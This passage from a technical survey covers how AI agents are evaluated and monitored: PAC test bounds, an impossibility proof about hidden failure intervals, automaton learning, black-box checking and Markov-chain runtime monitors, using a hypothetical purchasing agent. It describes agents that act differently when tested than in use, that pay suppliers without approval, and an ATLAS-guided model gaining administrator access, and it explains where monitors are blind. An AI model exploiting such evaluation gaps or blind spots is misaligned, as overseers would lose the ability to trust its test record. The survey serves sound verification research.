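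Real environments usually overlap, and then the evaluator can draw all the tests from one common pool and reweight the results. If a kind of request is twice as common in one office as in the pool, each such result counts double in that office's estimate. Large weights are a problem, because a few results then dominate the estimate. The χ² radius, V, measures how severe the problem is. For a given pool, one takes the average squared weight for each environment, subtracts one, and notes the largest of these values. V is the lowest figure that any choice of pool can achieve. It is zero if all the environments are identical, and m − 1 if they have nothing in common. The number of tests that suffices is on the order of

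(1 + V) · ln(m/δ)/α².

Suppose the hundred offices differ only in their share of supplier requests. If the pool is half staff requests and half supplier requests, no weight exceeds 2, so 1 + V is at most 2 for any number of offices. Testing each office separately would replace 1 + V with 100. The same pool would also expose version C almost at once, since the chance that ten tests include no supplier request is below 0.1%.

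Wu and colleagues assume nothing about how the model works inside, so their result would hold equally for a neural network or a lookup table. The randomness in the argument comes from the evaluator's own random draws. Because every loss lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a reweighted result cannot exceed 1 + V for any model. The evaluator splits the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages, to keep rare large weights from distorting the estimate.

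The guarantee requires the model to stay fixed throughout the evaluation and the evaluator to know the environments. It concerns the model's responses to the evaluator's queries, which for version D are not the responses it gives in use. Wu and colleagues show that the dependence on V is unavoidable for protocols whose weights stay within certain limits, but leave open whether this holds for all protocols.

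### Exact correctness and the hidden interval

"No payment without approval" is a claim about every request, and an average cannot establish it. For claims of this kind, the same three researchers prove an impossibility result, Theorem 3.10. The inputs are strings of n bits (n no longer stands for the number of tests), and the model either handles an input correctly or fails on it. The evaluator may choose up to T queries, each in the light of earlier answers, and must then estimate how many of the 2ⁿ inputs fail, with an error of at most M. If T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ/4, no evaluator can do this with a success probability of two thirds for every model, even if all the models are small circuits. The proof sets a trap:

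1. Flip a coin. On heads, the model is perfect. On tails, it fails on an interval of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, with the bit strings read as numbers, and the interval's position is random.
2. Consider an evaluator that makes no random choices. As long as every answer is correct, its procedure alone determines its next query. There is therefore a fixed list of at most T inputs that it will try if it never sees a failure.
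3. The chance that the hidden interval contains an input from this list is at most about T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ, or one quarter. In roughly three quarters of the tails cases, the evaluator sees exactly the record that a perfect model would have produced.
4. The evaluator must give a single estimate for this clean record. An estimate of M or less is too low for the flawed model by more than M, and an estimate above M is too high for the perfect one by more than M. Either way, the evaluator is wrong about three eighths of the time, which is more than the permitted third.

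Randomizing the evaluator doesn't help, because a randomized evaluator is a mixture of deterministic ones, and each of these errs too often on average over the coin flip and the positions. Knowing that the model is simple doesn't help either. A circuit can fail on an interval just by comparing the input with two fixed numbers, and the size of such a circuit grows in proportion to n. Wu and colleagues chose an interval because an arbitrary set of failures might need a far larger circuit.

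For inputs of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, and a tolerance of one million errors, the theorem rules out any evaluator that makes up to 2⁹⁸/2,000,001 queries, or about 1.6 × 10²³. At a billion queries per second, that many would take five million years. A few thousand answers are not enough to identify the circuit, even though it has a short description, because almost all the answers are "correct" and each one barely narrows down where the interval could be.

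The flawed model fails on about one input in 10²⁴. If users send random strings, nobody is likely to notice, and an average-case certificate would be true and useful. But it would be of little use against someone who knows where the interval lies, just as random testing is against the combination lock of Peled and colleagues.

Assumptions about a model's structure can make certification possible. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, which picks out certain input bits and reports whether the number of ones among them is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random test exposes a wrong one with probability one half. A model that computes the wrong function has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty tests, so passing them is strong evidence that the model is right on every input. *Certifiable Evaluation*,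 by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, assumes instead that a few underlying abilities account for a model's scores on all tasks, apart from noise, and derives guarantees for tasks that nobody has tested. Both guarantees depend on the assumed structure, which the tests presuppose and do not establish.

### Do trained models hide such intervals?

One objection to Theorem 3.10 is that its flawed model is contrived, since nobody trains a system to fail on a secret range of numbers. Training tends to produce regularities, and if failures follow a pattern, a moderate number of tests may reveal it.

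*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) provides evidence for this view. Its method measures how likely each test query is to elicit a bad response, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test to those in a much larger deployment. The trend is regular enough on a log-log plot that forecasting for billions of queries requires extending the line only slightly. The method accounts only for a change in the number of queries between test and use, not for a shift in the kind of query. It would therefore help the company with the 3-billion-test problem, but not with suppliers who were missing from the test set.

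Training can also leave errors in unexpected places. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models, on every multiplication up to a given size, with a fixed prompt and no calculator. It was right on all products of numbers up to 126, but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. If that were the only error among the 16,129 products up to 127 × 127, a random sample of 3,000 would miss it 83% of the time. The model also gave the wrong parity for the string 11000, after getting every shorter string right. The parity exception therefore doesn't help here, because a language model asked for a parity may not answer according to a parity function.

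Sato's measure, the zero-error horizon, is the largest size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Models with very different accuracy can have almost the same horizon. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model multiplied numbers up to 99 with 76% accuracy and the 7-billion-parameter model with 93%, but their horizons were 20 and 22. Exhaustive testing gives certainty within the horizon, but only for the prompt tested. The horizon of the 3-billion-parameter model varied between 9 and 15 depending on how the question was worded.

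These holes are natural and far larger than one input in 10²⁴, so the objection is right that they do not show that trained models contain anything like the hidden interval. But the objection replaces a proof with a conjecture about what training produces. That conjecture needs evidence other than a clean test record, because a model with a hidden interval would most likely produce the same record.

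Such evidence can come from inside the model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for a small model with 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. The proofs divide the inputs into parts and bound the performance on each. The resulting bound holds for any distribution over valid inputs, so it does not depend on D. The checks in *Attention at Absolute Zero* rejected the block that had passed 3,000 tests and proved that 23 others answer correctly at every input size, as long as the statements contain no cycle and each question concerns two different people. Those proofs take the block's input bits as given, so people still have to measure how accurately the language model turns text into those bits.

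## Model checking an automaton learned from tests

Proofs like these require access to a model's internals. A company that rents its purchasing agent lacks that access, but it can still try to establish a claim about every request by learning a state diagram from tests and having a model checker search it. The search covers every run of the diagram, however long. The result applies to the real agent only if the diagram is right, and most of the difficulty is in finding out whether it is.

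### L* on a small purchasing agent

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds a finite automaton. This is a state diagram with finitely many states, where each input leads from the current state to exactly one next state. L* needs answers to two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks what the system does on one sequence of inputs. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed diagram is right about every possible sequence. If the diagram is wrong, the answer includes a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the diagram and the system differ.

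To keep the example small, let the agent receive only two inputs, R and Y. R means an employee sends a request, and each further R means the employee sends the same request again. Y means the manager says yes. Each membership query checks whether the agent has paid by the end of a sequence of these inputs. Suppose this agent has a flaw that versions A to D lack. It pays without waiting for approval when the same request arrives for the third time.

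The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a version of L* that would proceed as follows:

1. The tester tries the empty sequence, R and Y. The agent has not paid after any of them, so the first diagram has a single state, in which the agent never pays.
2. An equivalence query on this diagram brings back the counterexample RY, after which the agent has paid.
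3. The tester looks for the point where the diagram went wrong. A Y leads to payment after R but not at the start, so these two situations need separate states. The tester adds R to the list of states and "one more Y" to the list of follow-up tests.
4. The tester fills in an *observation table*, with a row for each state and for each state followed by one more input.

| Inputs so far | Has the agent paid? | Has it paid after one more Y? |
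| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| R | No | Yes |
| RY | Yes | Yes |
| Y | No | No |
| RR | No | Yes |
| RYR | Yes | Yes |
| RYY | Yes | Yes |

The row for RY matches neither "none" nor R, so RY becomes a third state. Every other row matches one of these three, so the table is now *closed*. The tester can draw a second diagram, with states for "no request", "request waiting" and "paid". The diagram's only path to "paid" goes through the manager, so a model checker would confirm "no payment without approval".

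A second equivalence query returns the counterexample RRR. After this sequence the agent has paid, but the diagram shows the request as still waiting. The tester had merged RR with R because they gave the same results in both columns, but they give different results on a new follow-up test, "one more R". With RR as a separate state, the diagram has four states and matches the agent exactly.

The wrong diagram was based on eleven different sequences, and version A would have responded to all eleven in the same way. The equivalence query exposed the error. More membership queries of the kind L* makes would not have helped, because the table was closed.

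L* is efficient if someone answers those queries. For a system with m states and k inputs, the tester needs at most m²(1 + k) membership queries to fill the table, a few more to analyse each counterexample, and at most m equivalence queries. A system with 1,000 states and ten inputs would take up to 11 million queries to fill the table, which is feasible for fast software. Newer algorithms still depend on equivalence queries, and *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* proves that one such algorithm, L#, needs m − 1 equivalence queries in the worst case.

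### Why nobody can answer an equivalence query

In the lecture notes, a "teacher" who knows the system answers both membership and equivalence queries. With a black box, the tester can answer membership queries by running the system, but nobody can answer the equivalence queries. One sequence on which the automaton and the system differ is enough for a "no", but a "yes" requires them to agree on infinitely many sequences.

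Edward Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite set of tests, there is a different machine that would have produced the same results. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, give a short version of the argument. If the longest test has N inputs, a second machine can behave like the first for N inputs and differently afterwards, and it will pass every test. The second machine needs more states to count the inputs, so the tests may rule out small alternatives, but they can never rule out all the larger ones.

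The combination lock that Peled and colleagues use shows how fast the number of inputs a tester needs grows, even when the tester knows the size of the machine. Suppose there are k possible inputs and the lock jams after one secret sequence of length n. Each input completes at most one sequence of that length, so after fewer than kⁿ inputs, at least one sequence has not been tried. A lock with that sequence as its secret would have produced the same record as a machine that never jams. If the inputs are words from a list of 50,000 and the secret is three words long, kⁿ is 1.25 × 10¹⁴. At a thousand words per second, the tester would need about 4,000 years.

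Testers therefore replace the equivalence query with tests they can run. They either compare the diagram with the system on random sequences, or assume a limit on the system's size and test systematically up to that limit.

### Random sampling in place of the teacher

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the usual sample size. At the i-th equivalence query, the tester draws

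(1/ε) · (i · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

sequences and accepts the diagram if it predicts the system's response to all of them. The sample grows with i because every new diagram is another opportunity for a wrong one to pass by luck. The extra term holds the risk at the i-th query to δ/2ⁱ, and these risks add up to no more than δ. The accepted diagram then has a PAC guarantee for the distribution that the sequences came from.

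With ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, the second query in the purchasing example takes about 4,400 sequences. If only one real case in 10,000 includes a third request before the manager has replied, the sample has a 65% chance of missing the flaw. The tester would then accept the three-state diagram, and the certificate would be true, because the diagram is wrong in far fewer than 0.1% of cases.

Mayr and colleagues also prove that if the property holds on the diagram at that point, then with confidence 1 − δ the real system violates it on at most a share ε of sequences from the sampling distribution. So an exhaustive search of the diagram gives only a PAC guarantee for the system. The tester could have obtained the same limit by checking the property directly on 3,000 random sequences, without learning a diagram.

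The diagram is still useful because one sample covers every property that anyone later checks on it, whereas testing many properties directly requires a larger sample to keep the overall risk at δ. The diagram can also help the tester find violations that random sequences would rarely hit.

### Conformance testing and the number of states

The systematic alternative comes from Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978). Suppose the diagram has l states and the tester assumes the system has at most m. The tester brings the system into each state of the diagram, tries every sequence of up to m − l + 1 inputs from there, and then applies follow-up tests that distinguish the diagram's states. If the assumption is true and all tests pass, the diagram is exactly right, which answers the equivalence query with no ε or δ.

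The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that the agent has at most m states. For the three-state diagram and m = 3, the test suite contains only the eleven sequences already in the table, and the flawed agent passes. For m = 4, the suite includes RRR and exposes the flaw. But an agent that paid only at the tenth request would have eleven states, and a tester who chose m = 10 could miss it.

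Raising m is expensive. Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues (2013), in *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing*, put the cost on the order of

l² · m · k^(m − l + 1),

so each extra state multiplies the work by roughly the number of inputs. With two inputs, ten extra states cost a factor of more than a thousand. Some of the benchmark systems in Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, have 200 inputs, and there a single extra state costs a factor of about 200.

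Vaandrager and Melse consider the assumption unrealistic. Each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, so a tester who can't see the program has no sensible way to choose a small m. They propose limiting depth instead, by assuming that every state of the system lies within a few inputs of a situation the tester already knows how to reach. For a model of the FreeBSD operating system's network software, with 55 states and 13 inputs, a depth of two covers systems with up to 9,309 states. They prove that the Vasilevskii–Chow tests already give this stronger guarantee, although some newer methods that require less testing do not.

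This is a considerable improvement for the same tests. It helps with flaws close to normal operation, such as a payment at the third request, but not with a combination lock, whose last state is far from anything familiar. The number of tests also still grows exponentially with the depth.

### Black-box checking as a loop

Peled and colleagues run the model checker on every intermediate diagram instead of waiting for the complete one, because a rough diagram may already contain the violation. Pellen and colleagues later adopted this loop of searching, replaying and correcting. In the original procedure, which Gaudel and colleagues write out step by step, the tester runs the Vasilevskii–Chow tests when a search finds no violation. The tester first assumes that the system has no more states than the diagram, then allows one more state, and so on up to m. A failed test leads to a corrected diagram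 and a new search. If all the tests pass, the procedure reports that the property holds.

On the flawed purchasing agent, the property holds for the first two diagrams. The Vasilevskii–Chow tests find RY and later RRR. The third diagram contains a path to an unapproved payment, and replaying RRR confirms it. Pellen and colleagues add a monitor that checks each response against the property as it arrives, so in their version the tester would learn of the violation as soon as a test included RRR.

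Besides the limit m, Peled and colleagues assume that the tester knows all the possible inputs, can always reset the system to the same starting state, and gets the same behaviour from the same inputs. The list of inputs matters as much as m. If it contained a supplier's request, L* would try that input in its first round and find the flaw in version C, but C would pass at any m if the list contained only staff requests. The method can also run without a known m, but Peled and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then depends on how long the tester continues testing.

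### A violation is proof, a pass is not

When a replay ends in an unapproved payment, it shows that the tested agent can make one. That result doesn't depend on whether the rest of the diagram is right, how the tester chose the sequences or how many states the agent has. In Peled and colleagues' analysis of deadlocks (states that accept no further input, like the jammed lock), a tester who already knows the secret sequence can demonstrate the jam with about n + k inputs, enough to enter the sequence and then try each input once, but ruling out a jam takes on the order of kⁿ inputs.

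Refutation has one exception. Some properties, such as "every request eventually receives an answer", fail only on a run that never ends, and no test can run forever. The model checker can find a loop in the diagram in which the answer never comes, and Peled and colleagues have the tester replay this loop m + 1 times. A system with at most m states must have started two of the replays in the same state, so it could repeat the loop forever. Without a trustworthy m, the replays show only that the answer has not come yet. Partly for this reason, Pellen and colleagues restrict their study to properties that a finite run can violate.

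A favourable verdict is always only as strong as the equivalence test behind it, but its wording varies. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) describes a procedure that treats the learned automaton and the system as equivalent when testing has found no difference between them, and returns the result that the system satisfies the property. In the same situation, Pellen and colleagues' procedure reports that it found no evidence of a violation. A reader could easily take the first result for the stronger one, although both rest on testing that found no difference.

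### How well it finds bugs

Pellen and colleagues tested the method on 77 models of real systems. Most were models of communication protocol implementations (Bluetooth, SSH and DTLS), and 30 were models of controllers by the company ASML, taken from the RERS 2019 industrial benchmarks. The models had 310 known specification violations in total. Black-box checking found 304 of them over fifty runs with different random seeds, and a single run found 278 on average. The six it never found were all in the ASML group, where it found 96% of the violations.

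Black-box checking was also fast. For the 118 violations where the team could compare it with learning the complete diagram first, it needed on average 3% as many queries, and never more than 53%. (In the 2025 version of the study, Pellen and colleagues had reported 3.4%, and 94% for the RERS violations.) One ASML controller has 3,966 states, but diagrams with an average of 14 states were enough to show that it violates five of its 17 properties. Black-box checking found all of a selection of 48 violations, while a conventional testing tool with ten times the budget found 32.

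The saving almost disappears when there is no violation to find. On 43 systems that satisfied at least one of their properties, running the procedure to the end took on average 92% of the queries that full learning took, and in one case 117%. These figures exclude the last equivalence test, which the team could skip because it simulated systems it already knew and could stop as soon as the diagram was correct. A real tester never learns that the diagram is correct and has to decide when to stop looking for differences. Pellen and colleagues call the number of tests at that point "ultimately arbitrary". Other researchers took two days to learn a model of a real SSH implementation and spent about half of that time testing the final diagram.

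The 96% is therefore the share of known violations that the method finds, not the probability that a system which passes is free of violations. The protocol models also came from earlier automata learning. If one of those programs contained a flaw as deep as a combination lock, the earlier learners would probably have missed it too, and it would not be among the 310. This objection is weaker for the ASML controllers, because their code was generated from known state machines and other researchers could prove the learned models correct.

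### When the subject is a neural network

Before today's language models, researchers tried these methods on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In theory, such a network can follow rules that no finite automaton can express. Mayr and colleagues point out that L* may then never stop, because every automaton it proposes has a counterexample. Their version therefore limits the number of states.

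They also avoided modelling the whole network by learning an automaton of the violations alone, using membership queries that check whether a given sequence breaks the property. If the resulting automaton contains any violation, at least one is certainly real, because L* marks a state as a violation only after the network has broken the property on the sequence that leads there. If the automaton is empty, the property holds only in the PAC sense. For the purchasing agent, the first automaton would contain no violations, and it would pass the equivalence test if about 3,700 random sequences, with ε and δ as before, all satisfied the property. A final result of no violations is therefore equivalent to a record of passed tests.

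A language model that can read only a limited amount of text, and always gives the same response to the same text, has a finite number of states. But that number is far too large to use as m. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments and room for 100,000 of them, the number of possible texts has about 470,000 digits.

The tester has to work with a few abstract inputs instead. In Pellen and colleagues' set-up, a component called an adapter translates each abstract input into a concrete message. For a network protocol, this mostly means formatting the message correctly. For the purchasing agent, R would stand for every way of wording a request, and a diagram with a single R assumes that the agent treats them all alike. If the adapter always sends the same polite sentence, the verdict covers only that wording. Pellen and colleagues suggest that language models could help write adapters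 and extract properties from protocol documents, but did not use any in their study.

A new conversation resets a simple chatbot, but an agent that keeps notes or has changed a database is harder to return to its starting state.

Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. If the agent pays after RRR on Monday but asks for approval after RRR on Tuesday, the observation table has no single correct entry for RRR. A tester can switch the randomness off, but the diagram then describes a configuration that the company may not use. The tester can instead repeat each sequence and record how often the agent pays, which turns the automaton into a model with probabilities.

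## Markov models of AI agents and the memory they leave out

The standard automaton with probabilities is a discrete-time Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and, for each pair of states s and s′, a probability P(s′ | s) of moving from s to s′ next. This probability depends only on the current state, not on how the system got there. This Markov property makes chains easy to analyse, but it is a strong assumption about an AI agent, which may act on anything it has read since the run began.

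### What probabilistic model checking computes

An ordinary model checker determines whether a run can reach an unsafe state, and a probabilistic one computes how likely this is. Let x(s) be the probability that a run from state s ever reaches an unsafe state. It is 1 in the unsafe states and 0 in states with no path to one. Everywhere else it is the average over the possible next states:

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · x(s′).

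This gives one linear equation per state, and the model checker solves them together. Suppose a forgetful purchasing agent has a 1% chance of paying without approval each time it handles a reviewed request, and managers send back 20% of the requests they receive for another review. The probability x that the agent eventually pays a reviewed request without approval then satisfies x = 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.2 · x, so x is about 1.25%. This exceeds 1% because each returned request gives the agent another chance to skip approval.

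The same algebra gives the refund agent's chance of success with a larger step budget. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* puts the probabilities of moving between unfinished states in a matrix Q, and the probabilities of finishing successfully from each state in a vector r. The chance of success within d steps is the starting state's entry in (I + Q + … + Q^(d−1)) r.

Model checkers can also handle richer models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on Markov decision processes, which are chains with choices between actions. The paper's tool also supports versions in which each probability is known only to lie within an interval.

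### How ProbGuard estimates risk

ProbGuard, which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), applies this to agents at work. It adds one to the recorded count of every move that is possible in principle, then turns the counts into probabilities. If approval and payment are the only possible next steps, the purchasing agent's chain would give unapproved payment a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, after 20 clean requests, and 0.1% after 1,000. This is more cautious than PCML's zero, but the number reflects only the size of the sample.

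While the agent works, the monitor determines its current abstract state and looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from there. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Since the chain is fixed, the builders can compute the probability for every state in advance, which keeps each check below 50 milliseconds for household agents with up to 32 states. The fixed chain also means the monitor always returns the same probability for the same abstract state.

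Wang and colleagues call a learned chain M̂ (ε, δ)-PAC-correct if

Pr( |P_M̂(ψ) − P_M(ψ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ψ is the property, such as "the run never reaches an unsafe state", and M is the unknown true chain. P_M̂(ψ) and P_M(ψ) are the probabilities that a run of each chain satisfies ψ. The outer probability is over the random sample of traces.

To meet this definition, the builders need enough visits to every state. Their rule, which they take from earlier work on learning Markov chains, requires at least

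(1.1 · B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · v

visits, where |S| is the number of states. The factor v is at most 1/4 and shrinks when the observed frequencies are far from one half. B measures how much small errors in individual transitions can grow into an error in the probability of ψ. With eight states, ε = 10%, δ = 5% and B = 1, the rule requires up to 350 visits per state. With B = 10 it requires a hundred times as many.

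At the same ε and δ, Wang and colleagues calculate that their household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. Their driving chains stay in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so B exceeds ten million and the rule is impractical. For these chains, they drop the added counts and accept a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored and needs 185 to 1,016 traces. The experiments used only 30 traces per task or scenario, so none of the tested chains had either guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of usefulness. An ε of 10% is also loose, since a certificate with that margin may not distinguish an agent that always gets approval from one that skips it on every tenth request.

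### Results in kitchens and on roads

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and carried out tasks in a simulated home.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents almost all unsafe runs, but mainly because it stops almost all runs from finishing. The warning works better because it removes about two thirds of the unsafe runs and keeps four fifths of the completed tasks. This result may not carry over to other kinds of work. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle transactions, in which the safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, fewer than one task in twenty ended with a correct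 result and no violation.

For driving, Wang and colleagues used the Apollo simulator, whose software combines neural networks with hand-written rules. In all seven scenarios, the monitor warned of the violation before it happened, once 38.66 seconds ahead. But that warning came at θ = 70%, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At θ = 30% it raised no false alarms, and the warning in the same scenario came 12.57 seconds ahead. In another scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second ahead.

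### One state, two kinds of request

The proof of PAC-correctness assumes that an unknown Markov chain governs the agent and has the same abstract states as the learned chain. The guarantee limits the distance between the two chains. This assumption is additional to those that every PAC guarantee needs. Wang and colleagues call the Markov assumption a primary threat to their results and note that the guarantee does not cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction.

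Version C of the purchasing agent provides an example of such an error. Suppose the company learns a chain from a large random sample of real requests. Requests from colleagues and suppliers all pass through the state "reviewed, not approved, not paid". From there, 99% of the recorded requests go to approval and 1% go straight to payment, so the chain gives a 1% chance of unapproved payment. The true chance is zero for a colleague's request and 100% for a supplier's, so the estimate is correct on average but wrong for every individual request. A sample of ten million requests would only make the same 1% estimate more precise.

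The 1% is the suppliers' share of the requests, so testers who took half of their requests from suppliers would estimate a 50% chance for the same agent. ProbGuard samples inputs uniformly by default, but users who know the real distribution can change this.

No threshold θ can make up for the missing information. In the "reviewed" state, the monitor computes a 99% chance of staying safe, whoever sent the request. If θ is 99% or lower, it never intervenes, and if θ is higher, it intervenes on every request. The difference shows up in the abstract state only after the agent has paid.

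The chain can even get the averages wrong. Suppose the agent works in sessions of ten requests from a single sender, and 1% of sessions are with suppliers. The chain treats each visit to "reviewed" as independent, so it predicts at least one unapproved payment in 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of sessions. The real figure is 1%, because the unapproved payments all occur in supplier sessions, ten in each. No chain over these states can match both the 1% rate per request and the 1% rate per session, so the true chain that the definition refers to does not exist.

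### Repairs and what they cost

The direct fix is to add the sender to the abstraction. This splits "reviewed" into two states, with chances of 0% and 100%, so the monitor can stop every supplier's request in time. However, the model now has sixteen states, and the data must cover all of them. With the same ε and δ, ProbGuard's rule requires about 100 visits to a state whose next step is certain, even if B is 1. Suppliers send 1% of requests, so testers need about 10,000 random requests, or about 100 if they deliberately write as suppliers.

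Somebody also has to think of including the sender in the model's states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states. It learns decision trees that sort detailed situations into states, and refines them when counterexamples show that they are too coarse. Such a method might reveal that the sender matters if the logs contain the sender's address, but it cannot split states by something that nobody recorded.

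Longer memory has the same limitation. A chain can base its probabilities on the last k states instead of only the current one. With eight states, that means up to 64 histories at k = 2 and 512 at k = 3. This does not help with single requests to version C, because every request reaches "reviewed" by the same path. In the ten-request sessions, the previous unapproved payment reveals the supplier, but only if the chain uses the last three states (the payment, the arrival of the next request and its review). The chain would still be unable to predict the first unapproved payment in each session.

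ProbGuard adds one form of memory to its Markov chain. For rules such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, a 100-step countdown tracks how long the car has had to obey. But the probabilities of the car's next move still come from the memoryless chain, so in the same abstract state, the model gives the car the same chance of stopping in the next tenth of a second whether the light changed just now or nine seconds ago.

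Real agents show some memory of this kind. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty in the next action of SWE-agent, a coding agent. It was 2.16 bits without any context, 1.06 bits given the last action, 0.80 bits given the last two, and 0.79 bits given the last three. Two steps of memory therefore seem to be enough to predict this agent's usual next action, although an average over all steps is weak evidence about rare ones. Longer memory did not help to predict which runs would fail. Features based on the last two actions did slightly worse at this than features based on one, on average across their datasets.

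### Testing for missing memory

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le) tests whether one step of memory is enough by comparing a chain that remembers one state with a chain that remembers two. The test rejects the one-step chain if the two-step chain's better fit outweighs a penalty for its extra probabilities. In 15 simulated datasets with two-step memory, this test rejected the one-step chain every time, but a second test, which compares predicted and observed times to success, never did. A chain can therefore predict times to success well and still be wrong about what the runs depend on.

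Tran-Truong and Le found a close fit on held-out traces, but they generated those traces from real Markov chains. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a chain when there is one. As they acknowledge, it does not prove that the traces of working agents are Markov.

The memory test would detect no problem on version C. With single requests, earlier states contain no information about the sender, and in the sessions the relevant state is one step further back than the test covers. Another of their diagnostics would work for the sessions. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, all k attempts in a group succeed with probability Rᵏ. If the attempts share a hidden condition, that probability is higher. Here 99% of sessions contain no unapproved payment, compared with the 90.4% that independence implies. From that gap, the company could infer that something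 unrecorded affects the agent, but not what it is.

### Other models learned from agent traces

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that translates an agent's inputs and outputs into formal events and learns a Markov decision process from them. Unlike ProbGuard, it keeps updating this model while the agent runs, which matters if the transition probabilities change. The aim is to estimate how likely an agent is to fail under given conditions, rather than to predict whether it will fail.

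ATLAS can keep two situations with the same label apart, because Alergia merges only branches with similar continuations. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present this as an advantage over AgentGuard and over Tran-Truong and Le's method, both of which need abstract observations that already have the Markov property. If each trace of version C started with a label for the sender, Alergia could learn two separate "reviewed" states without anyone specifying them. Without that label, it would have no basis for separating them. Extra states also need data. One ATLAS chain has 57 states but comes from 20 runs of at most 20 turns, which gives no more than about seven observations per state.

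The ATLAS chains were still useful. A 14-billion-parameter model gained administrator access in 1 of 60 attempts on its own, and in 23 of 60 when a program tracked its position in the chain and suggested the next step. This is good evidence that the chains contain routes that work, but it does not test whether they leave out anything the original agent might do.

Cho and colleagues use an automaton that merges all histories ending in the same type of action, so its only memory is the last action. It has one state for each type of action plus a starting state, which gave between 7 and 43 states on twelve public datasets. On average, the automata could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. RPNI, an older learning algorithm that merged far fewer histories, produced tens of thousands of states on some datasets. It predicted the next action worse than a plain table of action frequencies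 because most of its states had occurred too rarely in the data.

Replaying runs did not help predict failure, because the automata replayed failed runs just as well as successful ones. Cho and colleagues therefore added features such as error rates, message lengths and how surprising each step was. With these, a randomly chosen failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one up to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. Their predictor also beat their own version of ProbGuard on all five datasets they compared, with average scores of 82% and 64%. But those datasets had no expert-written facts, so this version of ProbGuard had to use the last action as its state, and the comparison mainly shows how much ProbGuard depends on such facts.

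Cho and colleagues also prove a convergence guarantee. If every transition occurs in at least 1% of traces, about 700 independent traces are enough to recover SWE-agent's automaton with 95% confidence. The automaton records which action can directly follow which, and they stress that it is not the rule that generates the agent's behaviour. To remove one-off digressions, the algorithm deletes any transition that appears exactly once in the traces, unless it is the only way out of a state. This is a problem for a safety reviewer. A random sample of 100 real requests to version C has a 37% chance of containing exactly one from a supplier, in which case the algorithm would delete the only unapproved payment on record.

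### A language model's own probabilities

All these systems estimate probabilities from what an agent did. A language model also computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far. An analyst with access to these probabilities doesn't need to estimate them, and can build a chain whose states are whole texts and run a model checker on it. This chain has the Markov property by construction, because each state contains all the text so far, including a supplier's address.

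The chain's size makes it difficult to work with. Following only the ten most likely continuations at each of 20 steps leads to 10²⁰ texts. The chain also covers only what the model writes. The model's output probabilities don't cover whether a manager approves a request or what a payment system returns, so an analyst who wants to know how often the purchasing agent pays without approval would have to model those responses separately.

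## Convergence when the system may change

The convergence theorem of Bramblett and colleagues concerns the agent itself, whereas their soundness and completeness results concern only the recorded transitions. But the theorem assumes that the agent stays the same while the number of tests grows without limit.

### Three kinds of convergence

E. Mark Gold introduced *identification in the limit* in the 1960s to study how a learner could acquire a language from examples. The learner sees sentences one at a time and guesses a language after each. It identifies the language in the limit if it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. The learner need not know when this has happened.

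If the language has finitely many sentences, the learner can guess the set of all sentences seen so far. Once the last missing sentence appears, the guess is right and stays right. But even after a year without a new sentence, the learner can't tell whether another will appear. PCML's pessimistic model works like this learner, with transitions in place of sentences.

Gold also proved that a learner given only examples of what belongs to a language cannot identify every language that a finite automaton can recognise, even in the limit. The learner also needs examples of what does not belong. L* gets these from its membership queries, but someone who only watches an agent at work does not.

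*Almost-sure convergence* applies to numerical estimates, such as a failure rate. It means that, with probability 1, the estimate eventually comes within any chosen distance of the true value and stays there. Here too, the definition doesn't specify how many samples this takes.

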